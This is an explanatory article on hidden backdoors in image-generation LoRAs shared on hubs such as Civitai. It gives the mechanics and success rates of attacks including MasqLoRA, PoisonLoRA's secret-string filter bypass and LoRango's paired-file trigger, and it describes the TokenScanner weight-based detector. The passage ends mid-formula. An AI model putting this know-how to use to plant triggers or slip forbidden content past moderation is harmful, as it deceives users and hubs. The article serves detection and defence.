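# Scanning image-generation LoRAs for hidden backdoors on model-sharing hubs

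## How image LoRAs work and what a hidden trigger is

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Stable Diffusion is among the best known, largely because anyone can download and change its weights, the learned numbers that determine what it draws. A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a small file of changes to those weights. A user loads it on top of the full model, called the base model, to generate a particular character, product or painting style that the base model draws badly or not at all. People have made hundreds of thousands of these files and share them on public websites, or hubs, such as Civitai and Hugging Face.

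A backdoored LoRA works as its hub page describes until the prompt contains a trigger word that the page doesn't mention. The model then produces content that the LoRA's maker chose in advance. Whether anyone can detect such a file before it does harm depends on how words in a prompt affect the image and which part of that process the LoRA changes.

### From a prompt to a picture

*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) describes the design that Stable Diffusion follows. A program called the tokenizer first splits the prompt into tokens, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones from a fixed vocabulary. A neural network called the text encoder then turns each token into a vector, which in Stable Diffusion 1.5 is a list of 768 numbers. The vector depends partly on the tokens before it, so "bank" gets different numbers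 after "river" than after "savings". Stable Diffusion's text encoder comes from CLIP, an earlier model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. This encoder accepts at most 77 tokens, according to *Ultra-High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2025).

The picture begins as random noise. A second, much larger network, the U-Net or denoiser, estimates which part of its input is noise. The program removes some of that estimated noise and feeds the result back into the U-Net for another round. *Customization under Fire* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of poisoned LoRAs, used 30 rounds for each test picture. To save computation, all of this happens on a compressed version of the picture, which a decoder expands to full size at the end. According to the configuration file that Hugging Face hosts for an early release, the compressed version of a 512 by 512 pixel picture is a grid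 of 64 by 64 points with four numbers at each. The U-Net therefore handles 16,384 numbers, while the finished picture has 786,432.

Developers train the U-Net by adding a known amount of random noise, ε, to a compressed picture and then adjusting the weights to shrink the error

‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y))‖²

where z_t is the noisy picture, t the step number, y the caption, τ(y) the text encoder's vectors for that caption and ε_θ the U-Net's estimate of the noise. Because the caption is one of the inputs, the U-Net learns to use it. Someone who trains an ordinary LoRA minimizes this same error on a small set of pictures and captions of their own.

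The words enter the U-Net through its cross-attention layers, which compute

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V

with Q = W_Q·φ(z_t), K = W_K·τ(y) and V = W_V·τ(y). Here φ(z_t) stands for the U-Net's own description of the half-finished picture, and d is the length of a key. For each point in the picture, the layer compares that point's query (its row of Q) with the key of every token, turns the matches into proportions that sum to one, and adds up the tokens' values in those proportions. The key and value projections, W_K and W_V, are plain matrices, and each multiplies one token's vector at a time. A change to either matrix therefore reaches the picture by way of individual words, and anyone who has the matrices can calculate how much the change affects a given word without drawing anything.

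The U-Net in Stable Diffusion has about 860 million weights and the text encoder about 123 million, according to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026). *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) tripled the size of the U-Net and added a second text encoder. Newer models such as Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux replace the U-Net with a transformer, the kind of network behind language models. Much of the research on backdoored LoRAs still uses Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its offshoots, so the description above is the most relevant here.

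### The low-rank update

Hu, Shen and colleagues devised the method for language models in *LoRA* (2021). A programmer with the username cloneofsimo was the first to try it on Stable Diffusion, according to Hugging Face's *Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models (LoRA)*.

Take one weight matrix W, with d rows and k columns. Ordinary fine-tuning would adjust all d × k entries. Hu and colleagues instead freeze W and add to it the product of two thin matrices:

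W + ΔW, with ΔW = BA

B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where the rank r is small. Training adjusts only A and B. B starts as all zeros, so the model is unchanged when training begins.

In one of the widest blocks of Stable Diffusion 1.5, the key projection takes a text vector of 768 numbers and returns 1,280, according to ferrotorch's *sd v1 5 unet*, a published copy of that U-Net. The full matrix has 1,280 × 768 = 983,040 weights. At rank 8, B has 1,280 × 8 = 10,240 weights and A has 8 × 768 = 6,144, for a total of 16,384, or one sixtieth of the full matrix. Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When LoRA Betrays*, give 4 to 16 as the typical range for the rank. They count about 11 million weights in a whole benign LoRA for Stable Diffusion 1.5, against 860 million in the base model. Chen and colleagues put the usual file size between 2 and 200 megabytes, which makes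 LoRAs easy to share.

Low rank also limits what the update can do, in a way that matters for detection. At rank 1, B is a single column b and A a single row aᵀ, so the change that the LoRA makes to a word with text vector h is

ΔW·h = b (a · h)

The number a · h measures how far the word's vector h points along the direction a, and the adapter adds b to the output, scaled by this number. For vectors of a given length, the effect is largest when h lies along a and zero when h is at right angles to a. At rank 8 there are eight such pairs, and the total change, ΔW·h, is the sum of their effects. Its length is a reasonable measure of how strongly an adapter responds to a word, and it can vary greatly between words.

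Users can also adjust the strength of a LoRA, α, which is typically between 0 (no effect) and 1. The software then computes W + αΔW. Hu and colleagues instead use α for a constant that the trainer sets, and they multiply BA by α/r. Either way, the sum is a matrix of the same size as W, so a user can store it and run the model at its normal speed, and can later subtract the added term to recover W.

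A LoRA may alter the U-Net, the text encoder or both. Altering the text encoder changes a word's vector before the U-Net receives it, while altering only the U-Net changes how it processes the same vector. Lyu and colleagues describe training both parts together as common practice. LoRAs that alter only the text encoder seem to be rare. In *TokenScanner*, which presents a detector for backdoored image LoRAs, Liu and Zhang (2026) had to train 60 text-encoder-only LoRAs because public examples were so scarce.

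### Sharing, merging and re-uploading

A LoRA's page on Civitai usually lists preview images, a recommended strength and one or more activation words, which a user types to produce the advertised subject or style. The maker of a LoRA for a cartoon character might put an invented name in the caption of every training picture, so that the model learns to associate that name with the character. Civitai calls these activation words "trigger words", but security researchers use "trigger" for the hidden kind, so the two need separate names.

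Chen and colleagues describe users who choose LoRAs by preview images, titles and community ratings and have no practical way to inspect what else a file does. Users then apply the file in ways its maker did not plan. They load it onto a different base model from the one it was trained on, often a version of Stable Diffusion that another hobbyist has fine-tuned. They also combine several LoRAs by adding their scaled weight changes to the base weights, as in W + α₁B₁A₁ + α₂B₂A₂. If they like the result, they may upload it as a new resource. A hidden behavior in one LoRA can carry over to the mixture, and the uploader may know nothing about it.

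The figure most often used to show how many LoRAs people make comes from RunPod, a company that rents out graphics processors. In an undated RunPod case study, a Civitai engineer says that the site trained 868,069 unique LoRAs on RunPod's machines "last month alone." Chen and colleagues repeat the number as a monthly rate. The number counts LoRAs that users trained, many of which may never have had a public page, and it covers one month that both companies had reason to advertise. Chen and colleagues also give a count of uploads: 261 new LoRAs for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the hub LibLib in the month from July to August 2025. The two figures do not conflict, because the second covers only uploads for one ageing base model on one site.

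*Beyond LoRA*, a June 2026 Hugging Face post, gives the best figure for the share of image-generation files that are LoRAs. Hugging Face staff sampled 10,000 image-generation checkpoints, or saved model files, and identified 7,111 as LoRAs. Another 363 were LoCons and 11 were DoRAs, both close relatives of LoRA. The sample came from an external site that the post does not name, so the figure does not describe Hugging Face's own hub, although Liu and Zhang's summary could leave that impression. Chen and colleagues report that the most popular individual files reach hundreds of thousands or even millions of downloads, and that may matter more to an attacker than the totals.

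### Backdoors and who they harm

A backdoor is a behavior that someone deliberately adds to a model and that stays dormant until a particular input appears. In an image LoRA, that input is a word, phrase or character in the prompt, called the backdoor trigger. The content the attacker wants the model to draw in response is called the backdoor target. Without the trigger, the LoRA behaves as advertised, so its preview images and nearly everything users make with it look normal.

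Chen and colleagues assume an attacker with consumer hardware who trains or edits a LoRA and uploads it as an ordinary user. The attacker cannot alter the base model or the public datasets it was trained on, does not know what automatic checks the hub runs, and cannot predict which base model or other LoRAs downloaders will use with the file. Liu and Zhang define the defender as someone who has the LoRA file, the base model, the tokenizer and a collection of clean LoRAs for comparison, but does not know the trigger, the target or the attack method.

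Researchers who have built such files describe two uses for them. In one, the victim is an ordinary user who types the trigger by accident, because the attacker has picked a word that many people type anyway. Chen and colleagues tie a general word such as "sports" to a brand's logo, or the word "sexy" to a picture that contains a phishing link. Lyu and colleagues put an everyday adjective beside the activation word, so that "car" produces the advertised car and "cool car" produces whatever the attacker chose (a cat, in one of their examples). They list advertisements, political propaganda and extremist material as likely payloads. Image models often produce odd pictures, so the user has little reason to blame the LoRA, and Chen and colleagues point out that an attacker could pass off an unexpected logo as a glitch.

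In the other use, the person who types the trigger knows what it does. The attacker hides the ability to make sexual or gory images inside a harmless-looking LoRA and ties it to a string that nobody would type by chance, such as "pwd=234". The file passes the hub's review, which concentrates on visible material such as preview images, and anyone with the string can then make pictures that the hub forbids. Chen and colleagues suggest that an attacker might sell the string or use the file to damage a service by making it produce banned content. This can harm the hub, which may face legal liability, and anyone the pictures depict, though ordinary downloaders may never notice.

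Which defense helps depends on whether the trigger is meant to catch unsuspecting users or to be used by someone who knows it. Prompt-level detection checks a prompt, or the image it produces, while the model is in use. It can protect unsuspecting users, who would want the warning, but someone who knows the trigger and runs the model at home can switch the check off. Against that person, it helps only when the hub or another service generates the images. Adapter-level detection checks the LoRA file itself before anyone has typed a triggered prompt, so in principle it covers both cases. However, it has to work without knowing the trigger, which could be a common word that victims are likely to type or a rare one that they aren't.

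### Why an activation word resembles a trigger

Searching for words to which an adapter responds unusually strongly can flag benign LoRAs as well as backdoored ones. A benign LoRA's activation word is supposed to change the picture a great deal, and it gains that effect much as a trigger does in ordinary training. Liu and Zhang explain that every training caption containing a trigger word pushes the update further along the direction of that word's vector, so a word that recurs across the captions ends up with a strong response. The same arithmetic applies whether or not the maker disclosed the word.

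Liu and Zhang tested a version of their detector that judges single prompts, putting each LoRA's activation word into the innocent prompts, as a real user would. Across fifteen attack settings, the detector caught 95.91% of the triggered prompts on average. It caught only 69.0% and 75.6% on the two settings that follow Lyu and colleagues' adjective method. Liu and Zhang attribute these lower rates to the activation words, whose own strong responses make the trigger's response stand out less. But the detector caught every triggered prompt in two of Chen and colleagues' attacks, which were also tested with activation words in the innocent prompts. Activation words seem to hurt detection most when the trigger's response is no larger than theirs.

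A hidden trigger differs from an ordinary activation word in disclosure and intent. It helps to compare the words a LoRA responds to strongly with those listed on its page, but an unlisted word need not be malicious. Creators forget to list words, and a LoRA merged from three others may still respond to the activation words of all three. A strong, unlisted word is worth testing by typing it into a prompt and looking at the resulting images.

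### How researchers score a detector

Attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts that produce the backdoor target, so it measures the attack rather than the defense. Lyu and colleagues report 99.8% for their method on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to judge whether each picture showed the target. Chen and colleagues add an error trigger rate, which measures how often the hidden behavior appears by accident. An attacker wants this rate near zero.

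A detector's true positive rate is the share of backdoored items it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean items it flags. Liu and Zhang tested their file scanner on 840 backdoored LoRAs and 840 popular public LoRAs that they treated as clean. It flagged 811 of the backdoored files, a true positive rate of 96.55%, and 92 of the public files, a false positive rate of 10.95%.

Both rates depend on the threshold score at which a scanner flags a file as suspicious. Liu and Zhang set the threshold at the score that only the top tenth of their clean reference files reached. When they raised it to the score reached by only the top twentieth, false positives fell to 5.24%, but the scanner then caught only 84.29% of the backdoored files. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored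 item scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 50%, and Liu and Zhang's scanner reaches 95.96%.

These numbers can make a detector look better than it would be on a real hub, because half of the test files are backdoored and the share on a hub is presumably far smaller. Suppose, for illustration, that one file in a thousand is backdoored. Among 100,000 files, a scanner with Liu and Zhang's rates would catch about 97 of the 100 backdoored ones but also flag around 10,900 clean ones, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged files would be backdoored. For a hub, the false positive rate can therefore matter more than a few points of AUC.

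Adapter-level results are percentages of files and prompt-level results are percentages of prompts, so Liu and Zhang's 96.55% and 95.91% measure different things. A prompt-level detector that catches 95% of triggered prompts still misses one in twenty, and someone who knows the secret string can keep trying until a prompt gets through.

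## How hidden triggers are put into image LoRAs

To hide a trigger in a LoRA, an attacker has to fit both the advertised behavior and the hidden one into a few million weights. The most obvious method, which often fails in an adapter, is to add extra pictures to the training set and train as usual. For example, someone training a LoRA of a sports car could include photographs of a cat captioned "cool car". Successful attacks avoid this problem by changing particular parts of the model, and each kind of change gives a detector something different to look for.

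### Older attacks on whole models

Researchers put backdoors into complete image models before they tried LoRAs. Rickrolling, which Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting published in 2023, changes only the text encoder. Its triggers are letters from other alphabets that look like Latin ones, such as a Cyrillic "о" in place of an "o". A person reading the prompt notices nothing, but the tokenizer treats the two letters as different characters. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Backdooring Textual Inversion for Concept Censorship* that this gives the word a vector very unlike its usual one. The altered encoder can then steer the picture toward the backdoor target while the U-Net keeps its original weights. Few people would type a Cyrillic letter in an English prompt, but they might copy a prompt containing one from a web page.

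Chou, Chen and Ho's VillanDiffusion (2023) is a general method for putting backdoors in several kinds of diffusion model. For text-to-image models, the attacker adds a trigger to the end of ordinary prompts and trains the U-Net to draw a target image when the trigger appears.

A year later, in *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues showed that a few pictures can be enough to plant a backdoor. Personalization methods teach a model a new subject from a few pictures and a caption such as "[V] dog", where "[V]" is a made-up name. Huang and colleagues paired the captions with pictures of a different subject. In their main example, photographs of a Chow Chow taught the model to draw that dog whenever the prompt contained "beautiful car", while "car" alone still produced cars.

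Huang and colleagues describe two versions of the attack. One adds a new entry to the tokenizer's dictionary and learns a vector for it, leaving the U-Net unchanged. The attacker can register a pair of ordinary words, such as "beautiful dog", as a single entry. A prompt without that entry cannot set off the backdoor, because it lacks the vector that produces the target. The other version uses words already in the dictionary and changes the U-Net instead. Huang and colleagues recommend the dictionary version as more effective and stealthier, though anyone who compared the tokenizer with the standard one would find the extra entry. This version does not carry over directly to an ordinary LoRA, which contains only weight changes and no new dictionary.

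Liu and Zhang adapted the backdoor attacks Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion into LoRAs to test their scanner. Rickrolling originally altered a full text encoder, so they converted both of its variants into LoRAs that change only the text encoder. Their VillanDiffusion LoRAs change only the U-Net. For each attack setting, they combined five triggers with 24 targets to make 120 LoRAs, and checked that these could generate both clean and target images.

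These conversions, two variants of Rickrolling and one of VillanDiffusion, supply 360 of the 840 backdoored files in Liu and Zhang's main test. Liu and Zhang built their other backdoored files around 30 harmless LoRAs or concepts per setting, but they list no advertised subject or style for the converted ones. A real attacker would need one to get people to download the file. The converted files may therefore be easier or harder to detect than the same attacks in a LoRA that people would want to use.

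### Why extra pictures are not enough

Lyu and colleagues tested the obvious method, which is to train an ordinary LoRA on a mixture of clean car pictures and mislabeled target pictures with "cool car" in the caption. The LoRA still drew cars well, but the backdoor mostly failed. When they typed "cool car", the target appeared in only 5.4% of pictures on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 4.9% on SDXL.

The arithmetic of the low-rank update helps to explain this. Suppose the text encoder represents the plain phrase by a vector h and the phrase with "cool" by h + δ. The two phrases mean nearly the same thing, so δ is short. The adapter's contribution to the layer's output for the longer phrase is

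ΔW·(h + δ) = ΔW·h + ΔW·δ

To draw a car for one phrase and a cat for the other, the model needs a large difference between the two outputs, and the adapter can only supply it through ΔW·δ. The update has to respond very strongly along the short vector δ without changing the response to h. But training on the car pictures pushes the weights toward "car" for inputs near h, and training on the cat pictures pushes many of the same weights toward "cat" for almost identical inputs.

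Lyu and colleagues call this problem semantic conflict. They compare a low-rank update to a low-pass filter, which lets gradual changes through and smooths out sudden ones. The equation still allows a sharp response, since one of the update's few directions could in principle point along δ. Their claim is about what training produces in practice. The best support for it is that the success rate dropped back to a low level when they removed the part of their method that deals with the conflict.

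Closeness of meaning cannot be the whole explanation. Chen and colleagues tried plain poisoning with triggers that included secret strings unlike any ordinary phrase, and it succeeded in 0% to about 1% of pictures. They also adapted older attacks, including VillanDiffusion, to small LoRA training sets, with success rates of 0% to 7.4%. The highest rates came from the task of adding a brand's logo, where a harmless LoRA already scored 4% by chance. They attribute the low success rates to the combination of low rank and little training data.

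Liu and Zhang, by contrast, made working VillanDiffusion LoRAs, but they note that this attack uses far more training data than the public LoRAs they compared it with. Plain poisoning can therefore work in a LoRA when the attacker has plenty of data and a distinctive trigger. However, creators usually train on small sets of pictures, and an attacker who wants ordinary users to activate the backdoor needs a common word as the trigger.

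### MasqLoRA and the borrowed meaning

Lyu and colleagues' attack, MasqLoRA, changes both the text encoder and the U-Net. The step that overcomes semantic conflict happens in the text encoder. Instead of forcing the U-Net to draw a cat from a vector that means roughly "car", the attack changes the vector. An added term in the training objective pulls the trigger's vector toward the one that the base model uses for the target, and pushes it away from the one for the clean concept. The result should be

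T′("cool car") ≈ T("cat")

where T is the base text encoder and T′ is the same encoder with the LoRA loaded. The U-Net already draws a cat when it receives the vector for "cat", so it has much less to learn. By the time the two phrases reach it, they are no longer neighbors.

Lyu and colleagues tested this with "cool car" as the trigger and a cat, a dog or a plane as the target. For each target they generated 5,000 pictures with the trigger and 5,000 without. The 99.8% success rate on Stable Diffusion 1.5 is the average over the three targets, and the average on SDXL was 99.6%. Three older attacks that alter the whole model reached between 75.2% and 98.3% in the same comparison. The LoRA's ordinary pictures matched their prompts almost as well as those from a clean LoRA. Their CLIP score, which measures how closely a picture fits its text, was 31.42, compared with 32.36 for the clean LoRA.

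The attacker can push the vectors only so far apart. When Lyu and colleagues pushed too hard, the plain word "car" also began to produce cats, which any user would notice.

A version for style LoRAs works less reliably. The advertised function is an artistic style, such as oil painting or pixel art, and the trigger is the phrase "high-quality" placed before the style's name. The targets were six kinds of forbidden content, including nudity, gore and self-harm. The success rate ranged from 75.1% to 88.1% across all 36 combinations of style and content. This is still high enough to harm users, because "high-quality" is a natural phrase to use in a prompt.

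Lyu and colleagues also stacked up to four MasqLoRA modules on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The success rate for object backdoors fell gradually, from 99.8% with one module to 91.6% with four. Style backdoors fell from 81.4% to 65.5%. Ordinary picture quality also declined, as the CLIP score dropped from 31.22 to 27.3 for objects and from 30.6 to 23.4 for styles. Every module was backdoored, so the test is better evidence of whether several attacks interfere with one another than of what happens when a user mixes one bad file with several harmless ones.

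*LoRango* (2026), a later paper that presents a rival attack, lists MasqLoRA at 90.3% on SDXL over 3,000 pictures, compared with the original 99.6%. It is unclear how much of that comparison is a new experiment, because *LoRango* gives MasqLoRA a CLIP score of 32.01, identical to the one Lyu and colleagues published, which would be a surprising coincidence in an independent run. The two papers may also have used different targets. Either figure would make the attack a serious one on SDXL.

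MasqLoRA did much worse on the newer transformer-based models. *LoRango* reports success rates of 20% on Stable Diffusion 3 and 25% on Flux, but it used only 20 pictures for each model, so the true rates could be quite different. Lyu and colleagues tested only Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, and a version of the attack tuned for a transformer might do better.

The trigger's borrowed meaning is also the clearest sign of MasqLoRA. In a clean model, "car" and "cool car" have similar vectors, and a harmless LoRA hardly changes that. With MasqLoRA loaded, the similarity collapses at the word "cool" in both the text encoder and the U-Net, and Lyu and colleagues suggest detecting the attack by searching for such collapses. A defender can also compare the trigger's vector with and without the LoRA, since the attack only works if that vector changes a lot. File size is a much weaker clue because harmless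 files also vary widely in size. The MasqLoRA file for Stable Diffusion 1.5 has about 28 million weights, roughly 2.5 times as many as the clean comparison LoRA.

### Hijacking a common word

Chen and colleagues' attack, PoisonLoRA, has two forms, both of which change only the U-Net. One, called concept hijacking, ties a common word, such as "sportswear", to a logo or a phishing link.

The attacker uses someone else's popular LoRA to generate a small set of clean pictures, then makes a poisoned copy of each by adding the logo or link to the image and the chosen word to the caption. The attacker trains a new LoRA to imitate the popular one on clean captions and to reproduce the added content when the word appears. The attacker can offer this imitation for free, which is attractive when the original costs money.

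Concept hijacking probably avoids the worst of the semantic conflict because the poisoned picture is the clean picture with something added. For "cool car", MasqLoRA's U-Net must generate an entirely different subject, whereas for "sportswear", PoisonLoRA's must generate the same figure in the same style wearing a logo. Chen and colleagues also train the LoRA to tolerate small changes in its weights, to keep the backdoor working when users change the strength, switch the base model or merge files. At each training step, they estimate which small change would damage the result most and adjust the LoRA to perform well despite it.

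Each target was tested on five popular LoRAs, with 500 pictures per setting. GPT-4o judged whether the target had appeared, and people rechecked the pictures it rejected. When the prompt contained both the hijacked word and the LoRA's activation word, the phishing link appeared in 86.4% to 97.8% of pictures and the logo in 91.2% to 96.4%.

Without the activation word, the logo appeared about as often, but the phishing link's success rate ranged from 88.6% with one LoRA down to 10.8% with another. A tester who typed only the suspected trigger would have missed the link about nine times in ten with the second LoRA, so a suspected trigger is worth testing both alone and with the activation word.

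The backdoor leaves a strong response to the hijacked word in the U-Net's key and value projections, and often to related words too. In Liu and Zhang's example, the trigger "fashion" also raises the response to "fashionable". The text encoder is unchanged, so comparing its word vectors with and without the LoRA would show no difference.

### Writing a secret key into the weights

The other form of PoisonLoRA, task injection, is for someone who already knows the trigger. The attacker edits the key and value updates of an existing LoRA, without using any pictures, so that a secret string such as "pwd=234" has the same effect in cross-attention as a forbidden word such as "nude".

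Let h_key be the vector for the secret string, h_word the vector for the forbidden word, ΔW the original update and ΔW′ the edited one. At full strength, the edit aims for

(W + ΔW′)·h_key ≈ (W + ΔW)·h_word

while keeping ΔW′·h ≈ ΔW·h for the vectors of ordinary prompts. The U-Net then receives the same information from the secret string as it would from the forbidden word, and everything else stays nearly the same. Moving W·h_key to the other side shows what this requires of the adapter:

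ΔW′·h_key ≈ ΔW·h_word + W·(h_word − h_key)

The last term is the full difference between the base model's responses to two unrelated pieces of text. The adapter must supply all of this difference for the secret string and almost none of it for ordinary words. The length of ΔW′·h_key should therefore be large even though the string is unrelated to the LoRA's subject, which gives a detector a strong signal.

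The equation also shows that the edit cannot by itself teach the model to draw something new, because it redirects the secret string to an output that the model already gives for another word. The attack is useful for getting past filters that block that word.

Depending on the LoRA, the secret string alone produced sexual images 84.8% to 99.2% of the time and gory images 90% to 100% of the time. Adding the activation word sometimes weakened the effect, and with one LoRA it cut the rate of gory images from 98% to 28.4%. Someone who knows the secret string can avoid this by leaving the activation word out. Measured under the conditions they were designed for, the attacks succeeded about 93% of the time on average across all twenty combinations of target and LoRA.

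### Accidental triggering and survival

Chen and colleagues calculated their error trigger rates by subtracting how often the clean LoRA produced the same content. When the prompt contained neither a trigger nor an activation word, the rate was 0% for phishing links and gore, and between 0% and 4% for logos and sexual images. When it contained the activation word, which users would normally type, but no trigger, the highest rate was 6%.

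Chen and colleagues describe these rates as near zero, but even 4% is noticeable for sexual images, since a user who made a hundred pictures would expect to see about four. The rates are also rough. All are multiples of 2%, which suggests that each comes from around 50 pictures. If so, the true rate could be several percent even where the reported rate is 0%.

The attacks' success depends heavily on the LoRA's strength setting. In tests on one LoRA, called "line", the success rate of the phishing, logo and sexual-image attacks rose from near zero at a strength of 0.5 to more than 90% at 1.0, and stayed high above that. Chen and colleagues call this robust across typical settings, but at half strength a user would rarely see the hidden content. Judging by the equations, task injection weakens because the layer's output at half strength lies about halfway between what the secret string and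 the forbidden word would normally produce. An attacker could compensate by uploading the file with larger weights. A defender who tests a LoRA by generating pictures should use at least the strength its page recommends.

Merging weakens the backdoor but doesn't reliably remove it. Chen and colleagues combined a poisoned style LoRA, "bichu", with a harmless one, "mix4". When the two had equal weight and the prompt included the hijacked word and both activation words, the phishing link appeared in 97% of pictures. The rate fell to 72.8% when the harmless LoRA had 1.5 times the weight of the poisoned one. At that ratio, the hijacked word alone produced the link 29.4% of the time.

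The secret string for sexual images worked 80.4% of the time at equal weights and 46.4% when the harmless LoRA had more weight. Accidental triggering of sexual images rose to 4–10% in the mixtures, so merging can make a hidden behavior less reliable but easier to notice. Chen and colleagues also report nearly 100% success after more than five rounds of merging, but their one-to-one tests show that this result must depend heavily on the proportions.

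They also report nearly 100% success when a poisoned LoRA is used with a different base model. They created all their poisoned LoRAs on DreamShaper, a community version of Stable Diffusion, and their experiments cover eight such base models, including epiCRealism and majicMIX. Their files also passed the upload checks on two real hubs and worked there. Because the community models are closely related, these results are weak evidence about whether the attack would work on a different design such as Flux.

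### A trigger that is not a word

*LoRango* describes an attack that needs no trigger in the prompt. The attacker publishes two LoRAs that each work as advertised, and the hidden behavior appears only when a user loads both. The Signature LoRA adds a faint, fixed pattern to the values inside certain U-Net layers. The Payload LoRA contains two sets of changes that normally cancel each other out. The pattern keeps them from fully canceling, and the remaining effect changes the generated image.

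The matched-pair attack relies on layers that multiply one set of numbers by another, because in a purely additive network the effect of two LoRAs would be the sum of their separate effects. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 the pair produced the target in 97.9% of 3,000 pictures, and on SDXL in 98.7%. Either LoRA alone produced it in 2.8% to 4.6%. With four unrelated LoRAs also loaded, the pair's success rate on SDXL was still between 87% and 99%.

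The attack's obvious practical weakness is that the victim must download both files and use them together. An attacker could encourage this by advertising them as a set, such as a character and a matching art style. The attack is hard to detect because no word triggers the behavior. Trying every word on one file will therefore find nothing, and generating pictures with one file at a time will show only the advertised subject or style. The changes that make the attack work are in the U-Net's feed-forward layers, which process the picture's internal representation after cross-attention has combined it with the words of the prompt. A defender would have to test files in combination, and a large hub has an enormous number of possible pairs.

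### Hidden triggers that protect

Some people hide triggers for benign reasons. Wu and colleagues proposed using one to limit misuse of textual inversion, a personalization method that learns a new word vector for a subject, such as a particular building, without changing the model's weights. Creators can share the vector as a file of a few kilobytes, even smaller than a LoRA. Anyone who downloads the file can then make pictures of that building, including a false picture of it on fire.

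One scheme uses the same mechanism as an attack to block certain words. The creator lists the words and trains the new vector to respond to them with an unrelated picture. In one example, a user who asks for the building in a painting gets the building, but a user who asks for it "on fire" gets a red teapot.

In *THEMIS*, their 2025 paper on the finished method, Wu, Zhang and colleagues tested it on Stable Diffusion 2 and an earlier latent diffusion model. The blocked words covered deception, sexual material, illegal activity and shocking content. Human inspectors judged that 95% to 100% of pictures made with the protected vectors did not match the forbidden request. With ordinary vectors the figure was 2% to 47%, because the models sometimes failed to follow the request anyway. The block also worked when the user moved the words around in the prompt, and the single word "fire" triggered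 it 99.5% of the time.

Wu and colleagues did not test LoRAs, but a LoRA creator could in principle block words in the same way. A scanner might then flag "naked" in a LoRA of a real person because the creator had blocked it. Generating a test picture with the word would usually show whether the creator meant to prevent nudes, for example if the result is a teapot, or to produce them. Creators could make this check easier by listing the words they block, but misusers could also use a public list to learn which words to avoid.

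### What each attack leaves behind

A defender who has the file can look for the traces in the last column if the trigger is among the words or combinations tested.

| Attack | Component changed | Trigger type | Trace for a detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling, recast as a LoRA | Text encoder | Look-alike letter from another alphabet | The letter's vector moves far from its base-model value |
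| VillanDiffusion, recast as a LoRA | U-Net | Text added at the end of a prompt | Strong key and value response to the trigger; responses to other words may also be large because of the bigger training set |
| Personalization, new dictionary entry | Tokenizer dictionary and its word vectors | Made-up name or a pair of ordinary words | An entry missing from the standard dictionary |
| Personalization, existing words | U-Net | Name or phrase built from existing tokens | Changed U-Net weights; text encoder unchanged |
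| MasqLoRA | Text encoder and U-Net | Everyday adjective beside the activation word | The adjective's vector moves toward the target's; similarity between the clean and triggered phrases collapses |
| PoisonLoRA, concept hijacking | U-Net | Common word, often with the activation word | Strong key and value response to the word and its close relatives |
| PoisonLoRA, task injection | U-Net key and value projections | Secret string | Strong response to a string unrelated to the LoRA's subject |
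| LoRango | U-Net, including feed-forward layers, across two files | Loading the matching LoRA | No trigger word; the hidden behavior appears only when both files are loaded |

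## Scanning an adapter's weights against every word in the vocabulary

Someone who suspects a LoRA has a backdoor could, in principle, type every possible trigger word and look at the pictures. The tokenizer in Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 49,408 entries, so making ten pictures for each would mean almost half a million pictures per LoRA, which would take nearly six days at one picture a second.

TokenScanner, which Liu and Zhang published in September 2026, checks the same list without generating any images. It multiplies each entry's text vector by the LoRA's weight changes and measures the size of the result. If a few entries get a much larger response than the rest, the scanner flags the file and lists those entries as possible triggers. This works only if planting a trigger reliably produces such a response, which the mathematics of training gives some reason to expect.

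### Why training marks the trigger

Take one key projection. For a word with text vector h, the projection with the LoRA loaded returns (W + ΔW)·h. During training, the program calculates how a change in that key would change the error, which gives a vector g. By the chain rule, the gradient for the whole matrix ΔW is then g hᵀ, a matrix built from just those two vectors. If training adjusted ΔW directly in plain steps of size η, then after N caption words it would have built up

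ΔW = −η (g₁h₁ᵀ + g₂h₂ᵀ + … + g_N h_Nᵀ)

and the response to any word with vector h would be

ΔW·h = −η [g₁(h₁·h) + g₂(h₂·h) + … + g_N(h_N·h)]

Each word seen in training adds to the response in proportion to h₁·h, h₂·h and so on, which measure how closely that word's vector matches h, the vector of the word being scanned. The sum contains many near-copies of h if the scanned word appeared in many captions, but only partial matches if it never appeared.

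The vectors g also have to agree with one another, because repetition alone would not distinguish a trigger from a word like "a", which appears in most captions. If 300 training steps all push a word's key in the same direction, the total is 300 times one push. If the directions are random, the total is typically about √300, or 17, times one push. A trigger gets consistent pushes because the target appears in every picture whose caption contains the trigger and in no others. The word "a" appears in captions for both kinds of picture, so its pushes partly cancel.

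A LoRA trains B and A instead of ΔW. B starts at zero, so only B changes in the first step. Each term in the response then contains (A₀h₁)·(A₀h) in place of h₁·h, where A₀ is the random matrix that A starts as. Multiplying by A₀ projects both vectors to fewer dimensions, which roughly preserves their dot product, with more error at low rank. In later steps A changes too, and its rows always move along the vectors of words in the captions. Many trainers use the Adam optimizer, as Chen and colleagues did. Adam rescales the step for each weight, so the sums describe a tendency and would not predict the exact numbers in a file.

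In published attacks, the trigger appears often in the training data. Lyu and colleagues put it in 30% of their training samples. For concept hijacking, Chen and colleagues pair every clean image with a poisoned copy, so about half the captions contain the hijacked word.

### From the weights to a verdict

The text encoder gives a word different vectors in different sentences, so TokenScanner puts every vocabulary entry into four fixed sentence templates. That makes about 198,000 short sentences. For each one, the scanner keeps the vector h(w) that the base model's text encoder produces at the entry's position. It then computes a U-Net score:

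S_U(w) = median over layers of ‖ΔW_K·h(w)‖ × ‖ΔW_V·h(w)‖

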